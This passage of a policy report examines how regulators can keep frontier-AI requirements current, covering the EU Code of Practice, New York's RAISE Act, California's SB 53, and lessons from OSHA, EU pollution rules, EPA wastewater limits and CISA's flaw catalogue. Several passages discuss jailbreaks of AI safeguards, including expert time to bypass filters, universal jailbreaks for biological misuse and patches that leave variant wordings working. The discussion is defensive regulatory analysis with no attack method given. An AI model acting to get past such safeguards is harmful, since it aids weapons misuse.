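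DFS has not yet had time to show how fast it can update AI rules, but it has updated its cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. It circulated draft changes in July 2022, formally proposed them that November, published a revised proposal in June 2023, and adopted the final version in November 2023, about fifteen months after the first draft. Companies then had up to two years to meet some of the new requirements. If DFS worked at the same speed on frontier AI, a rule it began drafting in January 2027 would be final in about April 2028.

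A court could strike down a rule that went beyond what the RAISE Act allows. Federal officials could also try to stop the state from regulating at all. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. From January 2028, DFS must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with any changes it recommends to the act, giving legislators a regular reminder to update the parts DFS cannot change itself.

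California relies on recommendations alone. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must report every year on whether the legislature should update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and covered developers. The department can't change the definitions itself. The legislature has to pass a bill, which the governor can veto, as Newsom did with SB 1047. Even if everyone agreed, a recommendation made in January would probably not take effect until the following January. The recommendations also deal only with which companies and models the law covers, so adopting them would not require developers to use a better test.

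### Has American rulemaking become too slow?

Many American lawyers think that agencies now take far too long to make rules. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), the law professor Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" because courts, presidents and Congress had each added demands for analysis and justification. Agencies took years to finish a rule, avoided reopening old ones, and turned to informal guidance instead. If he was right, giving an agency power to make rules will do little to keep requirements current.

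Jason and Susan Yackee tested this claim in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), using data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. If procedures had ossified rulemaking, agencies should have struggled to issue rules, and rules subject to more procedures should have taken longer. The results largely contradicted these predictions. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and extra procedures seemed to speed rules up, although this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had already been waiting a long time.

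This is good evidence that rulemaking in general has not stalled, but an average over all rules is weak evidence about the most contested ones. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012), a reply to a later study by the Yackees, the legal scholar Richard Pierce argued that the problem mainly affects rules with high stakes and strong opponents. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 significant rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. Sixteen rules are too few to establish a general pattern, and neither study can count rules that agencies never tried to make.

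A small correction to a reporting form would be routine, but a rule that forced the leading AI developers to strengthen their safeguards would probably resemble the contested rules more than the routine ones. DFS could therefore keep much of its reporting system current by rulemaking, but it should expect a demanding safety rule to take longer than its cybersecurity rules did.

### How long a better practice waits

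Drafting is only part of the delay. Update lag is the sum of five periods:

- detection, until the regulator learns that a better practice exists
- assessment, until it decides that the practice is ready to be required
- drafting, until there is a final text
- adoption, until the responsible bodies approve the text
- transition, until companies must comply

A regular review cycle adds delay because a regulator may detect and assess a practice quickly but still have to wait for the next round of drafting. Suppose that drafting of a new Code begins every two years and takes nine months, followed by one month for approval, and that drafters consider only practices that researchers have shown to work before drafting begins. A practice shown to work just before drafting begins then waits ten months. One shown to work just after drafting begins waits two years for the next round and another ten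 months for drafting and approval, or 34 months in total. If practices are shown to work at a steady rate, the average wait is halfway between the two, at 22 months.

The wait depends on how often drafting begins, how long it takes and how late the drafters will accept something new. The first Code's drafters might have been able to add a practice until March 2025, when they published their last full draft, four months before the final text. The table gives the wait in months under several assumptions, with one month for approval and no transition period in every case.

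| How the Code is revised | Shortest | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two years, nine months of drafting | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| The same, but drafters accept new practices until four months before the final text | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| Every year, nine months of drafting | 10 | 16 | 22 |
| Every two years, three months of drafting | 4 | 16 | 28 |
| Every year, three months of drafting | 4 | 10 | 16 |

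Revising the Code every year would shorten the average delay before it includes a new practice by six months, and so would cutting the drafting time to three months. Annual revision helps more with practices that just miss a revision, but if drafting still took nine months, the experts would hardly finish one version before starting the next. Shorter drafting would give outsiders less time to find mistakes.

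A transition period can add as much delay as all of this. The first Code came out in July 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules until August 2026. Another year of transition would raise the average wait under a two-year cycle from 22 months to 34, and the longest from 34 to 46.

AI models can change a great deal before a new requirement takes effect. At AISI's estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 26-fold in 22 months and about 150-fold in 34. Nobody has a comparable doubling time for mitigations, so we can't tell from these figures how many better safeguards companies would be failing to use.

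The full wait in this calculation also applies only to duties that need a new text. These include fixed details, such as the minimum of five random samples for each evaluation in a Model Report, and any duty that the Code doesn't yet contain. The AI Office can clarify open terms such as "state-of-the-art" through guidance, without revising the Code.

### Models already on the market

When a requirement changes, the regulator also has to decide how to treat models already in use. The AI Act gave providers of models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties applied to newer models straight away, and enforcement began a year later (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

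In July 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. All three came out before the August cut-off, so their developers got two extra years to comply. The companies may well have withdrawn them by August 2027, in which case the duties would never have fully applied to the models the drafters had in mind.

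The Act is more lenient with existing high-risk systems, such as software that selects job applicants. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the new duties generally apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the deadline. This avoids forcing companies to rebuild products that were legal when made, but it gives them a reason not to update old designs. New York's RAISE Act has a similar problem. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one, so a model already in use when the act takes effect apparently needs no report until the developer substantially modifies it. Large developers must also explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

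Much of this leniency is unnecessary for models on a company's own servers. The company can route every request to an old model through a better filter, limit access, or improve its monitoring, all without changing the model itself. Changes to training are much harder. If a new rule required developers to remove dangerous biology papers from the training data, a company might have to retrain an old model from scratch, and withdrawing it would probably be cheaper.

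The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists model recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers. A recall can make a company shut down a model on its own servers or stop offering its weights for download, but it can't delete the copies that people already have or add safeguards to them. A regulator therefore has to apply its requirements to open-weight models before release. If it discovers a serious danger afterwards, it can only try to protect people in other ways, for example by warning hospitals or network operators.

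The Code's second appendix also lets a company do less testing of a new model if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, but a model that was on the market before the Code came out can also qualify. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The company must also compare the two models, partly with simple benchmarks, and check that the new one doesn't create a materially different risk.

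Comparing a slightly improved model with a reference model avoids repeating expensive tests. But it can leave an old judgement of safety in place after the evidence has changed. If researchers find a way to get dangerous help from the reference model, every model that relied on the comparison may have the same weakness. The Code gives the company six months to find another suitable reference model or apply the measures it had skipped. That might be reasonable for a minor doubt about the old tests, but it is too long if people are already using the weakness to cause serious harm. In that case, the company's general duty to reassess and mitigate risks should require it to act sooner.

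### A test from nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long had to decide when to impose new requirements on old installations. A reactor can run for decades, and changing its cooling or control systems after construction can be very expensive. The NRC calls such a change a "backfit", and its backfit rule requires the agency to justify imposing one.

The NRC first asks whether the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public or to make the plant comply with existing requirements. If so, it can order the change without showing that the benefits justify the cost. Otherwise it must show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs. Its analysis must cover the expected reduction in risk, the cost of installing and running the new equipment, and the cost of shutting down the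 plant during the work. It must also consider whether the change would make the plant more complicated and so create new dangers.

The first question matters because comparing only costs and benefits could let an owner keep running a dangerous plant just because repairs were expensive. In 1987 a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it did not clearly prevent the NRC from considering cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC rewrote the rule the next year.

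The same test could work for older AI models on a company's servers. Suppose a regulator wants all of them to have the stronger bioweapons filters that some developers now use. One old model can give someone without scientific training substantial help with a weapon, and an expert can get past its safeguards in ten minutes. The regulator could reasonably conclude that the filters are necessary for adequate protection, so the company would have to add them or withdraw the model, whatever the cost. Another old model fails even simple biology questions, so the filters would hardly reduce the risk and the regulator should not require them for that model.

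Cost would matter for a model in between, which offers some help and already has moderately good safeguards. The regulator would estimate how much longer an attacker would need to get past the new filter, and compare this with the filter's computing cost and the number of harmless requests it would block. Anthropic's figures suggest that such filters have become much cheaper to run, so one that would have been too expensive in 2025 might now be justified. The regulator would also consider how long the company planned to keep the model, since adding the filter might not be worthwhile if the company intended to withdraw the model within two months.

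The test would be harder to apply to AI than to reactors because nobody can yet say how many attacks a filter would prevent, which also makes the British ALARP standard hard to apply to AI. If an AI regulator had to prove a substantial benefit in numbers, it might never succeed, and old models would keep their weak safeguards. The regulator would do better to accept other evidence, such as how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, and to make the company show why an old model should be exempt from a safeguard that its newer models already have.

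### What frequent change costs companies

Companies spend time and money on every change to a requirement. Their staff have to read the new text, compare it with what they already do, and perhaps rewrite procedures or repeat tests. Companies may also put off a large investment if they expect the rules to change again soon. The chairs of the safety chapter wanted reviews at regular intervals partly so that companies could predict when changes would come.

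Small companies are likely to find this harder than large ones. Digital Magazin says that smaller providers rarely have separate teams for monitoring their models and for complying with copyright rules, while large companies can often add new duties to existing procedures. This is plausible, but it is the magazine's assessment rather than a measurement. The Code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply, including exemptions from some reporting.

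How much frequent changes cost the leading developers depends mainly on which requirements change. These developers already rewrite many of their tests as their models improve, so a new legal requirement for a better test may add little beyond the cost of running it. New security requirements may cost more, because protecting model weights from theft could require new hardware, new buildings or different working practices for hundreds of employees. When the Code came out, the European Commission gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of what signatories might need time to implement fully.

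A revision can therefore set a different transition period for each requirement. A regulator could require a new test starting with a company's next model release, give the company a few weeks to add a filter to models on its own servers, and allow a year for major security work. The company would then not get a year to add a filter just because the same revision required it to rebuild a data centre. The regulator could also publish most changes on a fixed date each year, so that companies know when to expect new duties, and make immediate changes only in emergencies.

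## What four older regimes show about keeping rules current

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show whether regulators can keep them up to date, but other regulators have tried to keep their own rules current for decades. American limits on workplace chemicals, EU rules on industrial pollution, American limits on power-plant wastewater and an American list of dangerous software flaws all depend on changing technical knowledge. Officials have taken from a few days to several decades to change just one of these requirements.

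### American limits on workplace chemicals

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a chemical workers may breathe in. Congress wanted the new agency to protect workers quickly, so it let OSHA adopt its first standards without a hearing or public comments, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992). OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA, found that most of the 1971 limits came from a 1968 table by ACGIH, a private association of industrial hygienists. Because OSHA had copied the figures into its own rules, the legal limits stayed the same when the association later revised its table.

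OSHA could use the shortcut only at the start. Afterwards it needed a full rulemaking for each change. Before 1989 it had issued only 24 standards for particular substances and three general ones. At that rate, it would have needed more than 300 years to deal with the 428 substances it decided to review in the late 1980s.

OSHA therefore put all 428 into a single rule in 1989. According to OSHA (1993), it left 51 limits unchanged and raised one, so it tightened or introduced the other 376. Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had gone too far, and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, sued over its own objections. They challenged both OSHA's procedure and its findings on many individual substances, according to the court opinion published by Justia.

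In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule, including limits nobody had challenged, because OSHA lacked substantial evidence for it. The agency had to show for each substance that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit and that employers could feasibly meet the new one. The court found that OSHA had often offered "mere conclusory statements" instead (wording from a later case, quoted in vLex 1992). Margaret Seminario, the AFL-CIO's safety director, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that it should have left the unchallenged limits in force. From 22 March 1993, OSHA enforced only the earlier limits, according to NOAA's *Federal Occupation Safety and Health Standards*. Most of those earlier limits still apply.

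The standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, according to *Workplace Safety and Health*, a 2012 report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural demands, changes in the agency's priorities and strict review by the courts. The general difficulty of making rules in the United States can explain only part of the delay, because other agencies were faster. OSHA took about one and a half times as long as the Environmental Protection Agency and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department, according to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012). Several experts told the auditors that defeats in court had taught OSHA to aim for standards no judge could overturn. OSHA officials denied this, saying they expected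 a lawsuit whatever they did, as EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports.

OSHA can also issue emergency standards. Occupational Health & Safety's *GAO Says OSHA Takes Too Long to Develop Safety Standards* (2012) reports that it had not issued one since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence too hard to compile. For urgent hazards, it relied instead on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised dangers. This duty is an open term, like "state-of-the-art" in the EU's Code of Practice, and OSHA has to prove each case separately.

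An AI regulator could easily repeat OSHA's mistake. If a state adopted FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards as law, the requirements would be reasonably current on the first day. But if each later improvement needed its own proof of significant risk, the state might never get past the first version. The proof would also be harder to find, because an AI regulator has nothing like the medical records of sick workers that OSHA can draw on.

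A legislature can avoid some of this by making a list as easy to update as it was to adopt. It can also make each requirement legally separate, as Seminario wanted for the chemical limits, so that if a company defeats one in court, hundreds of others stay in force.

### The EU's best available techniques

Large industrial plants in the EU, such as cement works and chemical factories, need a permit that reflects the best available techniques for limiting pollution. The European Commission identifies these techniques through a permanent exchange of information, which it runs from an office in Seville known since 2024 as EU-BRITE. EU law requires the Commission to include national governments, the industries concerned and environmental groups in this exchange.

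A technical working group for each sector collects and compares emissions data from plants across Europe. The data include short-term and long-term averages and each plant's operating conditions, so the group can tell a technique that works every day from one that worked in a single trial. The group then writes a reference document. According to *Best Available Techniques and BREF documents*, from Turkey's Environment Ministry, the document's conclusions become mandatory after a committee procedure and a Commission decision. The conclusions usually give a range of emission levels that good plants achieve. National authorities set each plant's limits accordingly, and the plant can choose how to meet them.

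The EU therefore has binding targets based on measurements from working plants. Industry accepts the method, at least in principle. BDI, the federation of German industry, calls the Seville process a milestone for industry and the environment, although it complains about the effort involved. EU-BRITE's *Science at the heart of EU Policy* credits the process with making consensus possible in the sectors that affect the environment most. EU-BRITE is judging its own work, but BDI's support makes the claim more believable.

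*Integrated Pollution Prevention and Control in Large Industrial Installations* (Schoenberger, 2009) reports that the process produced 33 reference documents between 1997 and 2009. Keeping them current has been harder. The European Commission aims to update each document within eight years of the previous version, but its own table shows that updates can take much longer. The ceramics document dates from August 2007. The kick-off report for its review dates from February 2021, more than 13 years later, and the formal draft from April 2026. Drafting took about five years, which BDI says is typical, so most of the delay came before work on the review started. The documents on cement and chlorine production date from 2013, so they are also more than eight years old.

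Existing plants then get four years to comply. Even if the Commission began a review exactly every eight years and finished it in five, the delay between engineers proving a technique and every plant having to match it would range from nine years, if they proved it just before a review began, to 17 years, if they proved it just afterwards. The average would be 13 years. Four years to comply can be reasonable for a plant, which may need to install heavy equipment during a planned shutdown, but a developer that only has to put a better filter in front of a model needs far less time.

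Data from working plants also favour techniques that companies already use. If a working group has data only from conventional kilns, it can't easily show what a new kind of kiln would achieve. The EEB (2024), a European network of environmental groups, argues for a more forward-looking approach, including new principles for deciding which techniques are best. The EU had just revised the law behind the process, partly to support its goal of climate neutrality by 2050. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty showing what a new test would achieve if no company had run it.

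Data collection in the Seville process would be quicker for AI. A group that studies ceramics has to gather data from many factories, but there are only a few leading AI developers, so the AI Office could collect their results in weeks. It already meets them in the Signatory Taskforce, though without the researchers and campaigners who would take part in the Seville process.

But the small number of companies also makes the exchange more sensitive. With only six leading AI developers, competitors could often guess whose safeguards had failed after ten minutes, whereas one plant's figures are hard to identify in a range covering fifty kilns. Attackers would be interested in the results too. The AI Office would probably have to keep individual results confidential and publish only the level it expected everyone to reach.

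Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Seville has a separate reference document on how to monitor emissions to air and water, so dust measurements from Spain and Poland are largely comparable. But the time an expert needs to jailbreak a model depends on who the expert is, what tools they have and which requests count. If each company measured its safeguards differently, the regulator couldn't derive a fair target from the results. It would do better to pay one outside team to test all the companies' models under identical conditions, as FAR.AI did with four of them.

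### American limits on power-plant wastewater

The US Clean Water Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its pollution limits for each industry on the "best available technology economically achievable". The EPA surveys plants, studies their treatment equipment and works out how little pollution a plant could release if it used the best equipment the industry could afford. The act also requires the agency to review the limits at least every five years.

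Despite that duty, the EPA left its 1982 rules for power plants in place for 33 years. The rules were based on letting dirty water stand in ponds until the solids sank, which does little to remove dissolved metals. Meanwhile, many coal plants installed scrubbers to wash sulphur dioxide out of their smoke, which moved pollutants from the air into the water. Environmental groups sued the EPA in 2010, and a settlement set a timetable for new rules, which the agency issued in 2015.

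The new rules required modern treatment for most kinds of wastewater but still accepted ponds for two others. One was "legacy" wastewater, which plants produced before the new limits applied to them. The other was leachate, the liquid that seeps from stored coal ash. The EPA argued that it lacked data on better ways to treat legacy wastewater, and that leachate made up a very small share of the industry's pollution.

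In *Southwestern Electric Power Co. v. EPA* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected both exceptions. It held that the EPA could not call ponds the best available technology when the agency's own studies had found that ponds were largely ineffective against dissolved metals and that plants were already using better methods.

The limits have since moved back and forth with changes of government. Under President Trump, the EPA postponed some of the 2015 deadlines in 2017 and loosened several limits in 2020. Under President Biden, it issued much stricter rules in 2024, which required many plants to stop releasing several kinds of wastewater by the end of 2029. After Trump returned to office, the agency moved in 2025 to push that deadline back to 2034. A company that bought equipment to treat its scrubber water to the 2015 standard would have done more than the 2020 rules required but less than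 the 2024 rules did. A cautious company's sensible response was to wait, which defeats the purpose of updating the rules.

The 2019 wastewater case shows that courts do not always hold updates back. The judges there struck down the EPA's use of an old method, whereas the judges in the OSHA case struck down new limits and so restored the old ones. The rulings differed in large part because the law required OSHA to justify every move away from the old limits, while a different law required the EPA to justify keeping the old method.

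The Code of Practice is closer to the Clean Water Act in this respect, because a signatory that keeps an old method has to defend it as state-of-the-art. The Future Society's proposed register of current measures could be used in such a dispute as the EPA's own studies were in the wastewater case. California's law has no comparable term, so a court there would have little basis for a similar ruling.

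### The list of exploited software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws that attackers are already using. It launched the catalogue in November 2021 with almost 300 entries, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA Releases Catalog of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Along With a Plan for Remediation* (2021). At the same time, it issued a binding directive, *BOD 22-01*, that ordered federal civilian agencies to fix every listed flaw, normally within six months for flaws with an identification number from before 2021 and within two weeks for newer ones.

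CISA could then add a flaw without changing the directive. *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean*, by Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, describes three requirements. The flaw must have an identification number, so that everyone knows which one CISA means. There must be credible evidence, for instance from a security researcher or another government, that attackers are actively using it. And defenders must be able to do something about it, usually by installing a patch. Checking these requirements can take days, and CISA sometimes has to press a manufacturer to finish its patch.

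The catalogue held 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries*. CISA added 187 in 2023, 185 in 2024 and 245 in 2025. It also changed the deadlines without changing the directive. Proteus-Cyber's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs* reports that CISA at first usually gave agencies one week, two weeks or six months, moved to three weeks by the spring of 2022, and later brought back the one-week deadline for some flaws.

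A case from November 2026 shows how fast this can be. Researchers disclosed a flaw in website software that nobody had maintained for many years. Help Net Security's *Exploited* (2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to the catalogue the following week and told agencies to deal with it by 27 November and check whether attackers had already got in. The flaw will probably never get a patch, so the researchers advised organisations to replace the software. The update lag, from disclosure to a binding deadline, was less than two weeks.

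The early results were good. By the autumn of 2023, agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws, and the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. According to The Record, CISA also told Congress that agencies' exposure to attack through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79% between the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, even though the catalogue had grown.

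All these figures come from CISA, which has an interest in showing that its programme works, and they count repairs, not prevented break-ins. Goldstein and colleagues compare federal agencies with state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service. These organisations could see the same catalogue but did not have to act on it. The share of flaws they left open for 45 days or more fell by 31%, less than half the improvement in federal agencies. The two groups differ in other ways, such as their budgets, so the directive may not explain the whole gap. The directive seems to have worked without fines. It made agencies report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

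Organisations outside the federal government have done worse. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose to 43 days.

Eventually the directive itself became outdated. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced it with a new one because, among other reasons, AI was helping attackers exploit flaws sooner after a patch came out (CISA (2026) describes this as "harmonizing and improving" its earlier directives). The agency now asks four questions about a flaw:

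- Is the affected system open to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
- Would the attack give total control of the system?

If at least three answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw. It has longer to fix less dangerous flaws and can leave some until the next system upgrade. When CISA tried the scheme on one large agency's flaws, 1% fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for an upgrade. CISA had been making the list longer every year. The new directive let agencies postpone less important work, which matters for any requirement that regulators keep adding to.

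Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet three-day deadlines, and expects such deadlines to be frequent. Of the ten flaws CISA added on 25 November 2026, eight had to be fixed within three days, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos alertó por 10 fallas que hackers ya explotan en comunicaciones* (2026). CISA had already added five others that week. Agencies had until 7 December to adapt their procedures to the new timelines, so it is too early to tell whether Beardsley is right.

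### Why some rules changed faster

| Regime | What officials need for a change | How long changes have taken | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workplace limits | Proof of significant risk and feasibility for each substance | 15 months to 19 years for a new standard | Evidence, procedure and lawsuits |
| EU industrial emissions | Data from plants, a working group and a committee vote | About five years, plus four for plants to comply | Late starts and long drafting |
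| US power-plant wastewater | A study of the industry and a new national rule | 33 years, then changes every few years | Inaction, lawsuits and changes of government |
| US list of exploited flaws | Evidence of an attack and an available remedy | Days | Missing patches or identification numbers |

CISA is fast mainly because its directive already requires agencies to fix flaws that attackers are using. To add a flaw to its list, CISA only has to show that attackers are using it and that agencies can do something about it. OSHA, by contrast, has to argue again for every chemical about how much risk is too much and what employers can afford.

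An AI regulator could divide its decisions in the same way. A law or code could set a standing rule that developers must fix any universal jailbreak for biological misuse that two independent teams have reproduced. The regulator would keep the list of such jailbreaks and set a deadline for each. For models on a company's own servers, the deadline could be a few days.

The list would have to differ from CISA's. CISA waits until attackers have used a flaw before listing it, which would be far too late for a method of getting a model to help with a biological weapon, so the regulator would have to list a method once testers had reproduced it. The regulator would also have to keep most of the list secret, but there are so few companies that it could send them the details directly.

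A regulator would find it harder to check a fix to an AI model than a software patch, which an official can check by its version number. A developer could block the exact wording of a jailbreak and leave a slightly different wording working, so the regulator would have to ask the testers to try again with variations. None of this would help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

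A list of known failures also does little to raise the general level of protection. CISA's catalogue shows agencies what to repair, but it doesn't make software companies write safer programs, and Goldstein and colleagues say they want manufacturers to prevent these flaws before release. Google and xAI likewise needed stronger safeguards overall, and repairing one jailbreak after another would have been a slow way to get them. Comparing all the leading developers, on the Seville model but every year, would be a better way to raise the general level.

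A duty to review has proved surprisingly weak without a way to enforce it. The EPA had a legal duty to review its limits every five years and the Commission had a target of eight, but the power-plant rules and the ceramics document both stayed in place much longer. The EPA moved faster after environmental groups obtained a timetable through the courts. It is unclear whether anyone could make the AI Office carry out its two-yearly review of the Code. Requiring the Office to announce the start date of each review in advance would help, since late starts caused most of the delay for ceramics.

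Officials can weaken an easily revised list as quickly as they can strengthen it. CISA's catalogue has so far avoided the fate of the wastewater rules. It started under President Biden, and the Trump administration shortened its most urgent deadlines. But fixing software in government offices has few organised opponents, while AI companies would have strong reasons to lobby against expensive safeguards. A legislature could let the regulator add requirements quickly but require it to publish its reasons and the advice of independent experts before removing any.

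CISA also faces little risk of lawsuits, because its directives bind only federal civilian agencies and one part of a government rarely sues another. No AI regulator will have that advantage when it regulates private companies. A developer that had to delay a product because of a new entry on a list might well sue, and judges could then demand the kind of evidence that OSHA failed to provide.

Governments can avoid some of these disputes when they are the customer. Six days after CISA issued its new directive, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for the federal government, announced matching rules for the companies that sell them. It made the rules mandatory from 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). A government that buys access to frontier models could similarly put a changing list of safeguards into its contracts. A developer could still refuse the terms, but it would lose the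 sale.

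## Staff, pay and technical means inside the regulator

CISA can add a flaw to its list within days because it has staff who can check the evidence that quickly. A regulator of frontier AI needs staff who can check evidence about tests and safeguards just as quickly, but it has to compete with the companies it regulates to hire them.

### What the staff have to do

In the EU, much of the work starts with the Model Reports. A reviewer has to notice weak tests and doubtful results, then read the transcripts or rerun a test. Someone also has to follow new research so that the office knows when last year's methods are no longer state of the art. Lawyers and policy staff then turn the findings into guidance or a revised text, which they may have to defend in court. A court struck down OSHA's 1989 chemical limits because the agency lacked substantial evidence for them, so technical staff need to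 record their reasons in a form a judge can follow.

Judging a method takes different skills from inventing one. A team that builds a new safeguard needs detailed knowledge of one model, computing power, and months to try ideas that fail. A reviewer needs to know how several companies approach the same problem and how tests usually go wrong. A regulator therefore doesn't need most of the inventors, but it does need some people with practical experience. AISI's staff, for example, raised a model's score by improving the software around it. A reviewer who had never done this might not suspect that a company's reported score was too low. At least some of the regulator's staff will therefore be people a leading laboratory would also like to hire.

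### The AI Office

In a statement published with the European Commission's final text of the Code in July 2025, the chairs of the safety chapter called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit, which supervises the most capable models. They wanted 200 in the whole team that implements the AI Act.

A year later, as enforcement began, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the safety unit's staff at 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* put it at 37. Earlier in 2026, Virkkunen had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The figures may differ only because people counted differently, and all of them are well under half of what the chairs asked for.

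The safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expected to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gives the increase as 38. The two units would then have about 110 people by the end of 2027. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, that unit would have only about 80.

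The AI Office's past hiring suggests that filling the posts will take longer than expected. In the autumn of 2025 the whole office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That November it planned to hire 53 more, partly to centralise enforcement (MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By August 2026 it had about 145 staff, according to a Commission official quoted in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an increase of about 20 in nearly a year.

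Senior posts also stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse. Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment that December in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of EU telecoms policy, but had not worked directly on AI safety, according to tportal. Someone who knows how the Commission works may be a good choice to run the unit, as long as the people under him know the technology.

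Pay is one reason for the slow hiring. Transformer found that the AI Office was advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax on their salaries, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Recruitment takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. The Commission hires only EU citizens and feels some pressure to balance nationalities, which further limits an already small pool of candidates. Many of the European experts who might apply have moved to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

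The office has still hired some very good people, including the Oxford researcher Jan Brauner, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. But by late 2025 at least two of its staff had left for AISI.

### How AISI recruited, and who can copy it

AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It now says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team.

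The chairs of the Code's safety chapter thought the EU should learn from how AISI recruited technical staff. An in-house team looked for leading researchers and approached them directly, sometimes travelling to California to do so. AISI paid technical staff much more than the government normally would and hired them much faster. Transformer adds that AISI can employ people of nearly any nationality in many technical roles. AISI's founders also kept it free of much of the usual civil service procedure.

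The Commission could copy the active search fairly easily, because it mainly needs a few recruiters who know the field. Offering higher pay is harder, since the EU has rigid pay scales. The AI Office also can't offer quite the same job, because its researchers have to prepare legal files and answer to a company's lawyers, while a researcher at AISI can spend most of the week on experiments. Conflicts of interest also matter more at a regulator, where someone who left OpenAI last year might have to decide whether OpenAI or one of its competitors should pay a fine. AISI only gives advice, so it can hire such people with less risk.

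### The American bodies

AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives the same figure, while the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which planned to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027, according to NIST's *budget updates and discussion* (2026).

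The plan has some political support. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to give the centre a permanent legal basis and authorise funding.

Money alone would not solve the centre's problems. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent head. AP also reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House could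 alter or suppress its findings. If the centre doesn't publish, state regulators also lose a source of expertise they could hardly afford to build themselves.

Each large developer must pay a share of the running costs of New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The office therefore doesn't have to rely entirely on the state's general budget, but developers now have a reason to object to extra hires. There seem to be no public figures yet for the office's staff or budget. California gave the work under SB 53 to existing agencies, including its Department of Technology, and there seem to be no figures for how many of their employees do it.

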